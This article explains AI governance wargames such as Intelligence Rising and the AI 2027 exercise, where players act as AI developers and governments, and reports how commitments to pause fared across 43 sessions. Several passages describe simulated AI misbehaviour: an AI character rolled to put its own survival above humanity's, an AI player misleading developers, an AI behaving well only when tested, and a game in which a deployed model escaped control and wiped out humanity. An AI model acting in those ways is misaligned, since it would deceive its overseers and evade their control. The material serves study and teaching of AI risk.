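# Wargames and tabletop exercises in which players represent frontier AI developers

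## What these exercises are and what they put to the test

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for opposing or competing actors and deal with the consequences. The modern form comes from Prussia in the 1820s, where an officer named von Reiswitz and his son devised a game of tactical manoeuvres that the head of the general staff introduced to the army. Businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations now use wargames too. Since 2017, a small number of AI researchers have run wargames about the companies that build the most advanced AI. Some players act as leaders of those companies, others act as leaders of the United States and Chinese governments, and in some games one person plays the AI.

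Developer players act as an AI company's leader or leadership team. They decide how fast to push research, which systems to release and how much effort to put into safety. Rivals may overtake them while they deliberate, and governments may regulate them, court them or take over their work. Real AI companies have published promises to take protective steps, and in some cases to stop, if their systems become dangerous in specified ways. The games put players in situations where keeping such a promise has drawbacks for them.

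### Wargames and tabletop exercises

Wargames have no generally accepted definition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines them by their players, whose decisions shape events and who must then respond to those events with new decisions. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of the Pentagon's wargaming by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, distinguishes wargames from military exercises, which move real troops and equipment, and from modelling and simulation, which mostly produce numbers. The subject need not be war. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) includes games about political crises, disasters and technology problems.

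Most of the AI games are tabletop exercises, meaning discussion-based wargames that last a few hours. Each player has a role, and a facilitator runs the session, narrates events in the game world and adjudicates, which means deciding the results of the players' actions. If a player orders the theft of a rival's AI model, for example, the facilitator can decide whether the theft succeeds by judgement, by a written rule or by rolling dice.

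The games vary widely in how much their rules fix in advance. Hogan and Brennen contrast quantitative games, where players choose from fixed moves with fixed consequences, with qualitative ones, where players may describe any action possible in real life and a moderator decides the result. In the 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built competing versions of a Cold War game, one of each kind. The AI games tend to be qualitative, though some have fixed rules for parts of the play.

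### From a three-person role-play to two families of games

In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and played out the future of AI with Cotton-Barratt and Page. The session "did not end well", according to CSER's page on *Intelligence Rising*, the game that grew out of it.

For the next two years Avin and collaborators ran freeform sessions. Players usually chose their own roles and could attempt anything they could think of and had time for, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's understanding of how the world works. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. The sessions covered a wide range of possibilities, but they differed so much that the designers found it hard to identify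 patterns across them.

From 2019 they therefore built a semi-structured version, with set roles and set rules for AI research. An early form had eight players: the American and Chinese presidents, their defence chiefs, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet and Tencent. This became Intelligence Rising, a game about radically transformative AI (RTAI), which CSER describes as AI that could change most of life and society in practically irreversible ways. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues later reported how people play it, drawing on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions.

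The other main family comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until it produces systems far beyond human ability. *AI 2027* reports that about 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario. The group also runs the exercise for others. Its *About Us* page reports over 30 runs and lists congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among past participants.

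The two families of exercises give players very different amounts of time. A session of Intelligence Rising often spans ten to fourteen imagined years, so players have time to strike agreements before the most dangerous systems exist. The standard AI 2027 exercise opens in April 2027 of the scenario, with the crisis already under way. An American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. A player who represents a developer and wants to slow down has only months to arrange it.

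### One turn, step by step

In the freeform games that Avin and colleagues describe, a session has four to eight turns. Each turn represents a year or two and has the same phases.

Players negotiate first. A developer player whose company is slightly ahead might offer the rival company a share of its safety research, then ask the American president for help against foreign spies. Next, players take private actions, which the others do not see. The same player might start a secret project to train a stronger system, regardless of what they told the rival minutes earlier, and the rival might try to hire away the project's best researchers. Players then take public actions, such as releasing a product, announcing a partnership or, for a government, passing a regulation.

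The facilitator then decides the outcomes, sometimes with a random number generator. Teams may learn the results of their secret moves privately. Everyone hears the rest in a "world update", a short account of the new state of the world that opens the next turn. For example, unemployment may have risen, and newspapers may be reporting that somebody has built a very advanced AI and that experts disagree about whether it is safe.

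The AI 2027 exercise moves faster. Turns take about half an hour and cover one to three months, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a session announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. The company's leadership and its safety team are separate roles, alongside the American government, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else in the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is truly uncertain. Dice can also settle facts that developer players would badly like to know. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session of about a dozen people. A dice roll at the start determined that his character would put its own survival above humanity's good if it had to choose between them.

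In the debrief after the last turn, the facilitator reveals whatever stayed hidden and the players discuss what they did. Avin and colleagues have players judge how well their characters met their goals, name the developments that surprised them and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved an action. Those disagreements are valuable to anyone who wants to learn about real behaviour from the game, because they mark places where the facilitator may have shaped the story more than the players did.

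### What the games were built to do

Elizabeth Bartels, who codirects RAND's Center for Gaming, argues that no game design serves every purpose, in research or in the classroom. Bartels's typology of policy games has four purposes. They follow from two distinctions, which Hogan and Brennen summarise: whether the game is meant to understand a problem or to address it, and whether research on the problem is young or mature. Applied to a company's promise to stop, the four come out like this:

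| Purpose | Aim and stage of research | What such a game could ask about a promise to stop |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Understand a problem, early | What pressures bear on a company when the danger appears? |
| Alternative conditions | Understand a problem, mature | Do players stop more often if the rival is a year behind instead of a month? |
| Innovation | Address a problem, early | What kind of promise would be easier to keep? |
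| Evaluation | Address a problem, mature | Does this company's existing rule hold up in a crisis? |

Teaching is a fifth purpose, and much of the AI gaming serves it. CSER gives Intelligence Rising three functions: to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible to policy staff and students, to pass on lessons from AI governance research, and to study how these audiences think about the problem. Only the last is research. The AI Futures Project has used its exercise mainly to explore how events might go and inform its own thinking.

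A game built to teach is weaker evidence about behaviour than a game built to measure it, largely because of how its designers choose what happens. A teacher who wants players to feel the danger of a race will make racing tempting and its consequences vivid. If the players then race and disaster follows, the lesson has worked, but the designers helped bring about both the race and the disaster. Failure in a wargame is also safe, so a curious player may ignore a warning just to see what happens. In the freeform games, Avin and colleagues even encouraged some unlikely moves, suggesting that about one action in ten be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This suits a game meant to explore surprising futures, but it makes a developer player's strange decision harder to read as a prediction.

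*Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) explains that measuring the effect of one feature of a game requires running the game many times in two versions that differ only in that feature, assigning players to the versions at random, and comparing the results. Goldblum and Reddie took this approach with SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation in which they controlled which weapons each player held, and found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. A similar experiment on AI would give half of the developer players a written promise to pause and the other half none. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell whether a player paused because of the promise or would have paused anyway.

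They also object that most traditional wargames are run only once, and that the staff who adjudicate can steer the outcome, deliberately or not. The objection about adjudication applies fully to the AI games. The first applies less, because their makers have run them dozens of times. Those repeated runs are less useful than they could be, however, because the designers kept changing the game. Intelligence Rising has gone through five versions for different audiences, and Goldblum and Reddie warn that such changes prevent meaningful comparison between runs.

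Teaching games can still provide some evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence handbook describes the line between training and analysis as blurred and says a game designed for one will probably be of some use for the other, although it also cites 1966 advice from Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College to pick one main objective. When interpreting the AI games, it is sensible to separate what players chose from what happened to them. A dice roll or a facilitator's judgement determines whether an AI turns out to be dangerous, but a player decides whether to release it after hearing a warning. That decision carries some information about how people act under that kind of pressure, even when the warning came from a script.

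### Four ways a promise to stop can fail

A conditional safety commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated step if a stated condition comes true. For example, a developer might promise that if tests show its model could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that reliably block such help. The condition is called the trigger, and it may be an ability of the model, as in this case, or a particular test result.

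A frontier safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes such commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, ties stricter security and deployment safeguards to rising levels of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, grades models by how much they could add to severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes release and further development depend on the grade and the safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and calls for tests to give warning before a model reaches one. The companies have since revised all three.

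The games test whether commitments like these hold once the trigger occurs and the promised step would mean losing ground to a rival. The commitments can fail in four ways, and games show some of these better than others.

The company may never notice the trigger, perhaps because nobody ran the right test or because the test missed the ability. A misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also behave well whenever it is being tested. In a game, the rules and the facilitator determine how much warning a developer player gets, so a session in which everybody misses the danger is mostly evidence about the design of the game.

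The company may also notice the trigger and carry on. Its leaders see the test result but go ahead because a competitor is close behind, or because they persuade themselves the result is a fluke. The written rule doesn't change, but nobody follows it. Tabletop exercises are well suited to showing this failure because the player makes the choice during the exercise, knowing about the warning.

A company can also rewrite the rule by raising the threshold, replacing the promised pause with something milder, or adding an exception for when rivals do not pause. Some revisions are reasonable, because a company may learn that it set a threshold badly. A revision is a failure when it removes the promised step just as the old wording would have required it. A game can show this only if the developer player starts with a written rule and has the power to amend it. Even then, the player can amend the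 rule in a sentence, while a real company might need months of drafting and a board vote.

Finally, a government may override the commitment by ordering the company to continue or by taking over the project and running it under its own rules. If a company continues because officials have hinted at their displeasure, that is not an override, because the company still made its own decision to ignore the trigger. Whether an override happens in a game depends a good deal on who plays the president and what powers the facilitator lets that player use.

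## How game rules represent alignment difficulty and the payoff of safety research

A developer player deciding whether to stop needs some idea of how likely the AI is to be dangerous and how much safety research would lower that risk. Nobody knows either figure for future AI systems, so game designers have to assume both. Their assumptions determine how much players give up by being cautious. If safety research in a game takes many resources and barely works, a player's decision to skip it is weaker evidence of human recklessness than it would be if the research took few resources.

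### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. The companies used to be Alphabet and Tencent, but they have changed with the industry. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) mentions OpenAI and DeepSeek, with Google or another company joining when there are enough players.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe the version behind their 43 sessions. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for briefing players, adds the winning conditions and the dice rules. A turn goes like this:

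1. Each team chooses two "policy actions", which can be anything its members think of. The limit of two makes attention scarce. A company that spends one action on lobbying and the other on recruitment has none left for investigating its rival.
2. Each team assigns all its "AI talent", meaning its researchers, to projects. Safety research and capability research draw on the same people.
3. Each team decides what to keep secret. It may hide its research, but the slides require at least one of the two policy actions to be public.
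4. The facilitator resolves every team's choices at once. No team sees what the others chose that turn before committing itself.

Teams use hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget to take policy actions. Research follows a technology tree, in which earlier technologies unlock later ones. One lane of the tree covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and reward. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build RTAI in one of two forms. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a single agent pursuing goals. The other is "comprehensive AI services", Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together cover the same range of work.

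Dice rolls determine whether research succeeds. In the early version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project, and a 5 or 6 is a success, according to the slides. If one success is enough to complete the project, four units of talent have an 80% chance and three have a 70% chance. Moving one of four units to safety work would therefore lower the team's chance of completing that turn's capability project by about ten percentage points.

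Choosing safety research can set a team's capability work back further over later turns, because capability research produces resources for more research. On the sample cards in the slides, a general language model gives its developer one extra unit of talent, a text-completion product adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds to soft power. Safety research helps mainly at the end, when a team deploys RTAI and finds out whether the system is safe.

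A team wins by safely developing RTAI or by leading the others by three points in any one resource for a full turn. Everyone loses if a team develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures, or if global stability, a shared score for the condition of the world, falls to zero. The early version had a similar measure called "world chaos", which covered harms such as AI hype distracting governments from inequality and climate change. In the later version, players can also spend actions to reduce "concerns", which are specific harms from AI products. The slides list no victory that all four teams share.

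### The safety check and a worked example

When a team deploys RTAI, a dice roll called the safety check decides whether the system is safe. Safety research improves the odds. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending for everyone.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the game. If two companies each deploy a system with a 0.6 probability of being safe, the probability that both are safe is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If one company does enough research to raise its system's probability to 0.9, the probability that both are safe rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If both do the research, it rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

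Both companies enjoy the improvement, whoever pays for it. To see what this does to their incentives, suppose that a safe ending is worth 1 to each company, and that the extra research costs the company doing it 0.3 in lost ground on capability. Their expected payoffs are then:

| | B skips the research | B does the research |
|---|---|---|
| **A skips the research** | A 0.36, B 0.36 | A 0.54, B 0.24 |
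| **A does the research** | A 0.24, B 0.54 | A 0.51, B 0.51 |

A and B each do better by skipping the research, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and end up with 0.36 each, although both would have preferred 0.51. Economists call this a free-rider problem because safety research benefits both companies, and each would like the other to do it.

The result depends on how much safety research costs. Below 0.18, each company gains by doing the research even if the other does nothing. Between 0.18 and 0.27, a company gains only if the other does the research too, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Between 0.27 and 0.45, both gain from an agreement to do the research, but each is tempted to break it. Above 0.45, both are worse off even if they keep the agreement. A facilitator who raises the cost from just below 0.27 to just above it can therefore change the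 players' main problem from trusting each other to resisting the temptation to cheat.

A player who distrusts a rival also has less reason to be careful, quite apart from the fear of losing the race. If A believes B's secret project has only a 0.1 chance of being safe, improving A's system from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the joint probability that both are safe from 0.06 to 0.09. Sharing discoveries can raise this probability without further research. If A's discoveries can bring both systems to 0.9, giving them to B raises the joint probability from 0.54 to 0.81, though doing so might also help B deploy sooner.

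Separate rolls also treat the systems' alignment failures as independent. Two real companies might use similar training methods and miss the same flaw. If their systems always succeeded or failed together, the probability that both are safe in the first case would be 0.6 instead of 0.36. The game's rule therefore makes each additional deployment more dangerous than it would be if the outcomes were perfectly correlated. With four independent systems at 0.6 each, the chance of a safe ending falls to about 0.13.

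### Why the last turn is different

Delaying deployment is valuable only if there is time left to deploy later. Suppose a developer player in the middle of a session can deploy at 0.6 now, or spend a turn on research and deploy at 0.9. Waiting is attractive if the rival will probably wait too. On the last turn, the player can only deploy at 0.6 or finish the session without deploying, and holding a system back for more testing does not win the game. Players also face the effects of any disaster only until the debrief.

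This end-of-session effect can spread to earlier turns. If both companies expect a reckless deployment on the last turn, restraint on the turn before looks less useful, and each has a reason to move first. Game theorists find the same unravelling in repeated games with a known end. Uncertainty about when the game will end weakens the effect. The slides give a range of four to six rounds of about half an hour each, but players can still use the clock to guess which round will be the last.

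In the original freeform version, according to CSER, play typically continued until RTAI emerged. That avoided an arbitrary last turn but may have created a different pressure, because a successful pause would have delayed the event that usually ended the game. More time would help, but a full game already takes four to five hours and the abbreviated one about three. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and "it just doesn't work".

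Real companies face deadlines, such as a funding round or a rival's launch, but they expect to keep operating afterwards. A decision to deploy in the middle of a session is therefore better evidence of how developers would behave than the same decision on the final turn, when players face no later consequences in the game. Designers could reduce this problem by ending the game at a random point, or by giving teams credit if the world is still safe when time runs out.

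### Values fixed at the start in the AI 2027 exercise

In the AI 2027 exercise, a dice roll at the start of the session determines the AI's values. Adler, who played the AI, then gained new abilities each round, including the ability to train stronger AI systems.

Developer players face different kinds of uncertainty in the two games. In Intelligence Rising, a company cannot see a rival's secret research, but a dice roll at the safety check determines whether its own system is dangerous. Research can improve the odds, but no test before the roll can show that the system is dangerous. In the AI 2027 exercise, the AI's values exist from the beginning. Developer players can look for signs of those values in the AI's behaviour, and the person playing the AI can try to mislead the developers.

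How a game represents alignment affects which promises it can test. For example, players might promise to pause if tests show that a model is deceiving its developers. In the AI 2027 exercise, that evidence might appear, and the players would then have to decide what to do. In Intelligence Rising, the safety-check rule alone could never produce it. A more suitable promise for that game would set a minimum chance of safety, such as never deploying below 0.9. Intelligence Rising is better suited to showing how much risk players will accept, and the AI 2027 exercise to showing how they respond to ambiguous evidence.

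A drawback of rolling at the start is that the first AI's values become a matter of luck that no developer player could have influenced. From then on, whether safety work helps depends largely on whether the facilitator thinks a particular measure would succeed. The human player also limits how capable the AI can be. Adler observes that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his, so an exercise may understate how hard it would be to catch a very advanced AI. An exercise could also overstate this difficulty, because a player who knows exactly what the character wants may pursue it more single-mindedly than a real AI would.

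The games also differ in how players can slow AI progress. In Intelligence Rising, capability advances when teams assign talent to it and roll well, so if every team moves its researchers to safety, progress slows directly. In the AI 2027 exercise, AI abilities grow at the pace forecast in the original scenario, so a developer player who wants more time has to persuade others to depart from the facilitator's timetable.

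### A race with no players

Some racing follows from assumptions like these even when nobody is playing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model in which several teams compete to develop the first powerful AI. It has five main ingredients:

- **Number of teams, n.**
- **Capability, c.** Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
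- **Safety, s.** Each team chooses a level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- **Enmity, e.** A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. At e = 0, teams do not care who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Information.** Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

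The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The number μ measures how much capability matters. Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh that gain.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows any capability. Suppose all teams choose safety s, and one of them reduces its own level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The benefit is therefore εse/μ. The team also had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs ε/n. Setting the benefit equal to the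 cost gives:

s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the world faces an even chance of disaster. Putting μ = 1 into the formulas for all three information conditions gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
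|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a larger μ. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are competing.

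Surprisingly, the world is safest when teams do not know even their own capability. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, so it takes fewer precautions when a rival is close. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful whether or not a rival is close. Private knowledge is therefore much safer than public knowledge at high values of μ, although in the table public knowledge can be safer when μ and enmity are both low.

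Intelligence Rising also assumes that safety work uses resources that could have gone into speed, that winning is valuable, and that haste can cause a disaster that everyone suffers. But while only the winner's safety level matters in the model, every team that deploys in the game must pass the safety check, so coming second with an unsafe system still ruins the ending. The model also leaves out negotiation, government orders and the possibility that a team will catch a rival cheating. The model's finding about information is therefore a poor argument for secrecy in the games, where players may need to see each other's work before they will trust an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder trust.

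### How much of the racing comes from the rules

The designers of Intelligence Rising acknowledge that they built in some pressure to race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments act early. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce to explore competition, and welcomed the resulting tension because it encouraged creative play. Players do generally race, partly because of these design choices.

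The slides define who wins and when everybody loses, but players must decide for themselves whether a rival's victory is better than a shared disaster. A player who sees no difference behaves like a team with enmity e = 1 in the mathematical model, while one who would gladly accept a rival's safe AI has much lower enmity. Players can also share safety research or merge their projects, both of which Armstrong and colleagues recommend in some form to reduce the danger. A team that refuses an offer to share safety results when it would lose little by accepting reveals more about its enmity than one that simply assigns its researchers to the most rewarding cards.

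Racing built into the rules can also be realistic. The talent rule reflected what the designers saw in 2019, when DeepMind's concentration of leading researchers helped it attract more of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that strong competitors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, later weakened the case for a winner-takes-all model, while computing power became a dominant source of advantage. A race in the game is more informative when its rewards resemble those facing real companies, so designers have to keep the rewards up to date. They could measure how much the rewards influence play by giving some groups a shared victory condition, or safety cards with immediate benefits, and leaving the other rules unchanged.

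### Quick rulings and newer designs

Written rules cover only part of what happens in a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators still had to make many judgements in real time, which could be difficult. Facilitators also differed in how they handled some questions, including how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe. Two groups could therefore take the same precautions but face different odds of a safe system because they had different facilitators. Anyone comparing the groups' decisions to deploy would need to know what odds each group thought it faced.

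This problem is worse in games with fewer rules. In the 2026 essay *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer describes playing an early version of *The Endgame*, created by D. Scott Phoenix. About 40 people played AI companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI over three rounds. The game did not model resources, so a company could simply announce a new model, and players had little idea what the game master would allow. They were also unsure whether the AI team represented an independent superintelligence or people misusing powerful models. The designer accepts that Phoenix needed rules that players could learn quickly, but argues that the game is not a useful simulation without resource limits.

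The essay proposes a different rule, in which each new model would earn its developer money but also carry some chance of becoming dangerous. The AI players would start as spectators and gain abilities as more advanced models appeared, with their true strength probably hidden from everyone else. Making models would use up chips, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Risk would then accumulate throughout the game instead of depending on one final roll. If each model had a 5% chance of becoming dangerous, ten models would carry a 40% chance that at least one did. Developer players would repeatedly decide whether to continue, and an early accident could give them a reason to stop before the worst systems existed. The proposal is still a design idea, with no results from play.

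Contrary Sim, a game from Contrary Research for five teams, is set in a world inspired by AI 2027 and uses no dice. Teams submit their decisions privately, and an AI game master processes them together and narrates what happens, so a human facilitator does not have to rule on dozens of actions in a few minutes. The AI game master also decides how hard alignment is. A developer player therefore cannot calculate the odds as they could with a published dice rule, and a researcher would have to run the same decisions through the game several times to find out whether the AI rules on them consistently.

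## What developer players did in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising

The rules of Intelligence Rising reward speed, but they also let a company assign researchers to safety, share discoveries with a rival or hold back a finished system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the main published account of how players used those options, based on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Developer players usually raced, often kept research secret and left much of their safety work until late in the game. No team that was ready to deploy RTAI delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

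### How the facilitators reconstructed the games

The study relies on what facilitators remembered and wrote down, without recordings or player surveys. Three of its four authors ran the games. Avin facilitated 20, James Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, with more than one of them present at some sessions. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, did not facilitate and led the process of collecting their lessons:

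1. After a game, the facilitator could fill in a form describing the early, middle, late and final stages and ranking the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and competition for talent. Forms exist for 17 of the 43 games.
2. Saeri prepared a summary for each facilitator of the forms from that person's own games, leaving out the other facilitators' forms.
3. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions. One asked which storylines, strategies and player behaviours kept recurring.
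4. The three facilitators then sorted their answers into groups together, in a session that Saeri led.

Facilitators also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. At least about 15 games had neither a form nor a client report, so the facilitators had to rely on memories that could be up to four years old. Online games were harder to follow because players used many parallel video chats and private messages.

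Each facilitator wrote a separate list, which reduced the chance that one person's memory would shape the others' answers. The three were still not fully independent, as they acknowledge, because they had designed the game together and exchanged lessons throughout the period.

The study mostly describes how often something happened in words, without counts:

| What happened | How often, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
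|---|---|
| Technology companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
| At least one team championed AI safety | In almost every game |
| Teams deceived one another | In most games |
| More than one team reached RTAI on the final turn | Often |
| The runner-up's side attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or develop RTAI jointly | In a few games |
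| A team delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

Most of these descriptions are imprecise. "Often" could mean 15 games or 30, and three people might remember the same mixed record differently. "Never" is easier to check from memory, because one counterexample would disprove it and a team that refused to deploy would have been memorable.

### Racing, recruiting and secret research

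Developer players competed hardest for "AI talent", which in this version of the game covers data and computing power as well as researchers. They poached staff from rivals and favoured projects that would increase their research capacity. In one example, Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa. In another, Tencent funds university scholarships and recruits through its popular video games.

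The rules encourage this behaviour, but players also raced before the designers added formal victory conditions, so the prospect of an official win cannot explain all of the racing. When Avin and colleagues tested the first semi-structured version, which had no such conditions, players in almost all games kept putting as many resources as they could into more advanced AI, even when the benefits were unclear and earlier advances had already proved risky.

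Avin and colleagues found that the growing number of research options could overwhelm players. Some players then chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and some aimed for one particular long-term technology. A team that headed straight for the top of the technology tree might therefore have been simplifying its decisions as well as trying to beat a rival. The designers thought real developers might face a similar problem if AI speeds up research and opens many new directions at once.

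Players could keep their research secret to avoid helping competitors, but rivals often stole it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of research secrets or AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the most common events in all their games. Teams that had neglected security could discover near the end of a game that a rival had their work. In one example, Tencent runs a secret project to build and deploy RTAI, and the American government attacks it with help from Microsoft.

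In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model, teams sometimes take fewer risks when they cannot see how capable their rivals are. The facilitators observed that public research nearly always led to racing, which seems to fit the model. This is weak support, because the facilitators do not report that secrecy made teams more careful, and secret projects in the game created a risk of theft that the model leaves out.

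### Promoting safety and postponing it

Developer players spent a lot of time telling governments that AI safety mattered. They lobbied the other side's government as well as their own, mostly during the negotiation phase. Some backed this up by assigning researchers to safety projects, coordinating that work with another company or setting up a safety organisation with a government.

Companies trying to reach RTAI nevertheless tended to postpone safety work. Some ignored it until the very end. Others tried to persuade governments to fund it or coordinate a shared effort, so that they would not bear the cost alone. As RTAI came within reach, companies rushed to move researchers to the safety technologies they had missed and encouraged other teams to do the same, while still preparing to deploy.

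Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this hypocritical, but the description fits some of these companies better than others. When safety research benefits everyone but slows down the company that does it, a company can sincerely want it done and still refuse to do it alone. Such a company can reasonably ask a government to make every company contribute. A company that makes the same request while secretly continuing to race is using safety as cover. The study does not separate the two groups, so its results don't show how many developer players were insincere and how many wanted others to contribute too.

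Deception was common. Teams often used underhanded tactics in private while publicly criticising others for unethical behaviour. American companies went behind their government's back much more often than Chinese companies did. Players on the Chinese company and government teams spent most of their turns planning together, although nobody had told them to. The Chinese government's players also tended to prioritise safety research, sometimes by having Tencent assign its researchers to it. Independent audits might have exposed a company's secret work, but players rarely prioritised them.

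The facilitators concluded that players portrayed AI companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end. This may partly be because players who knew little about technology executives fell back on a stereotype of a reckless company. In the early tests, Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about or can do, but not of what a technology chief executive or the head of an AI lab does.

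In almost every game, a player championed safety, sometimes starting only halfway through. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this could reflect the player's own beliefs or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. A safety champion often helped steer the game towards more careful deployment but could not guarantee a good ending.

### No team held back a finished system

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy RTAI the option to delay. No team in the 43 games chose to delay over imminent safety concerns. Many players knew about AI safety before they arrived and had spoken about its importance while playing an AI company.

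The facilitator explicitly offered the option, so the teams cannot simply have overlooked it. This is the study's most useful evidence about developer players because it concerns a choice they made themselves.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a later session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, but nobody had put any resources into safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher, the moderator, warned the players that an AI catastrophe was inevitable under these conditions and that they would do better to collaborate. They kept racing, and one team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. In the game, the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

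The players in Paris decided to continue after a clear warning, but they did not choose the extinction that followed. TIME notes that the rules include the creators' view that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. If that view is wrong, the same decision might lead to a quite different outcome in a real deployment.

The 43 games are enough to show that delay was rare among groups like these. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not give the exact number of teams that faced the choice, so any estimate of how rare is rough. If each of n teams independently had a probability p of delaying, the probability that none would delay is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 40 teams, this falls below 5% once p exceeds about 7%. If only the 17 games with forms are counted, the threshold for p rises to about 16%, which still suggests that fewer than one team in six would have delayed.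 These figures apply only to similar players facing similar choices, and the games were not fully independent, because the same three people ran them.

The study does not report each team's odds of having a safe system when it decided whether to deploy, so it is hard to say how reckless the teams were. Deploying at a 95% chance of safety is far less reckless than deploying at 40%, and a team that had finished most of its safety research might have seen little reason to wait. The facilitators' remark that companies cut corners near the end suggests that many systems were not that well prepared.

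Timing also made delay unattractive. More than one team often reached RTAI on the final turn, when waiting left no later turn to deploy. Earlier in a game, waiting could expose the finished system to theft or attack. In a hypothetical example with numbers not taken from the game, a team's system has a 0.6 chance of being safe now and a 0.9 chance after another turn of research. During that turn, there is a 0.5 chance that a rival will steal the system and deploy it first, with only a 0.4 chance of safety.

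Deploying immediately gives a 0.6 chance of a safe ending. Waiting gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, so a player who cares only about safety should wait. But waiting lowers the team's own chance of deploying a safe system from 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so a player who cares only about winning should deploy. If the chance of theft rose above 0.6, the player who cares only about safety should deploy too. The same decision could therefore come from ambition or from a reasonable fear of what a less careful rival would do. Better security would make the motive easier to identify, because it would remove that fear as a reason to hurry.

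### Why some groups paused earlier

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that games frequently ended better when players paused AI development before reaching either form of RTAI. The pause gave them time to check safety thoroughly and often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators add that such caution may be less realistic.

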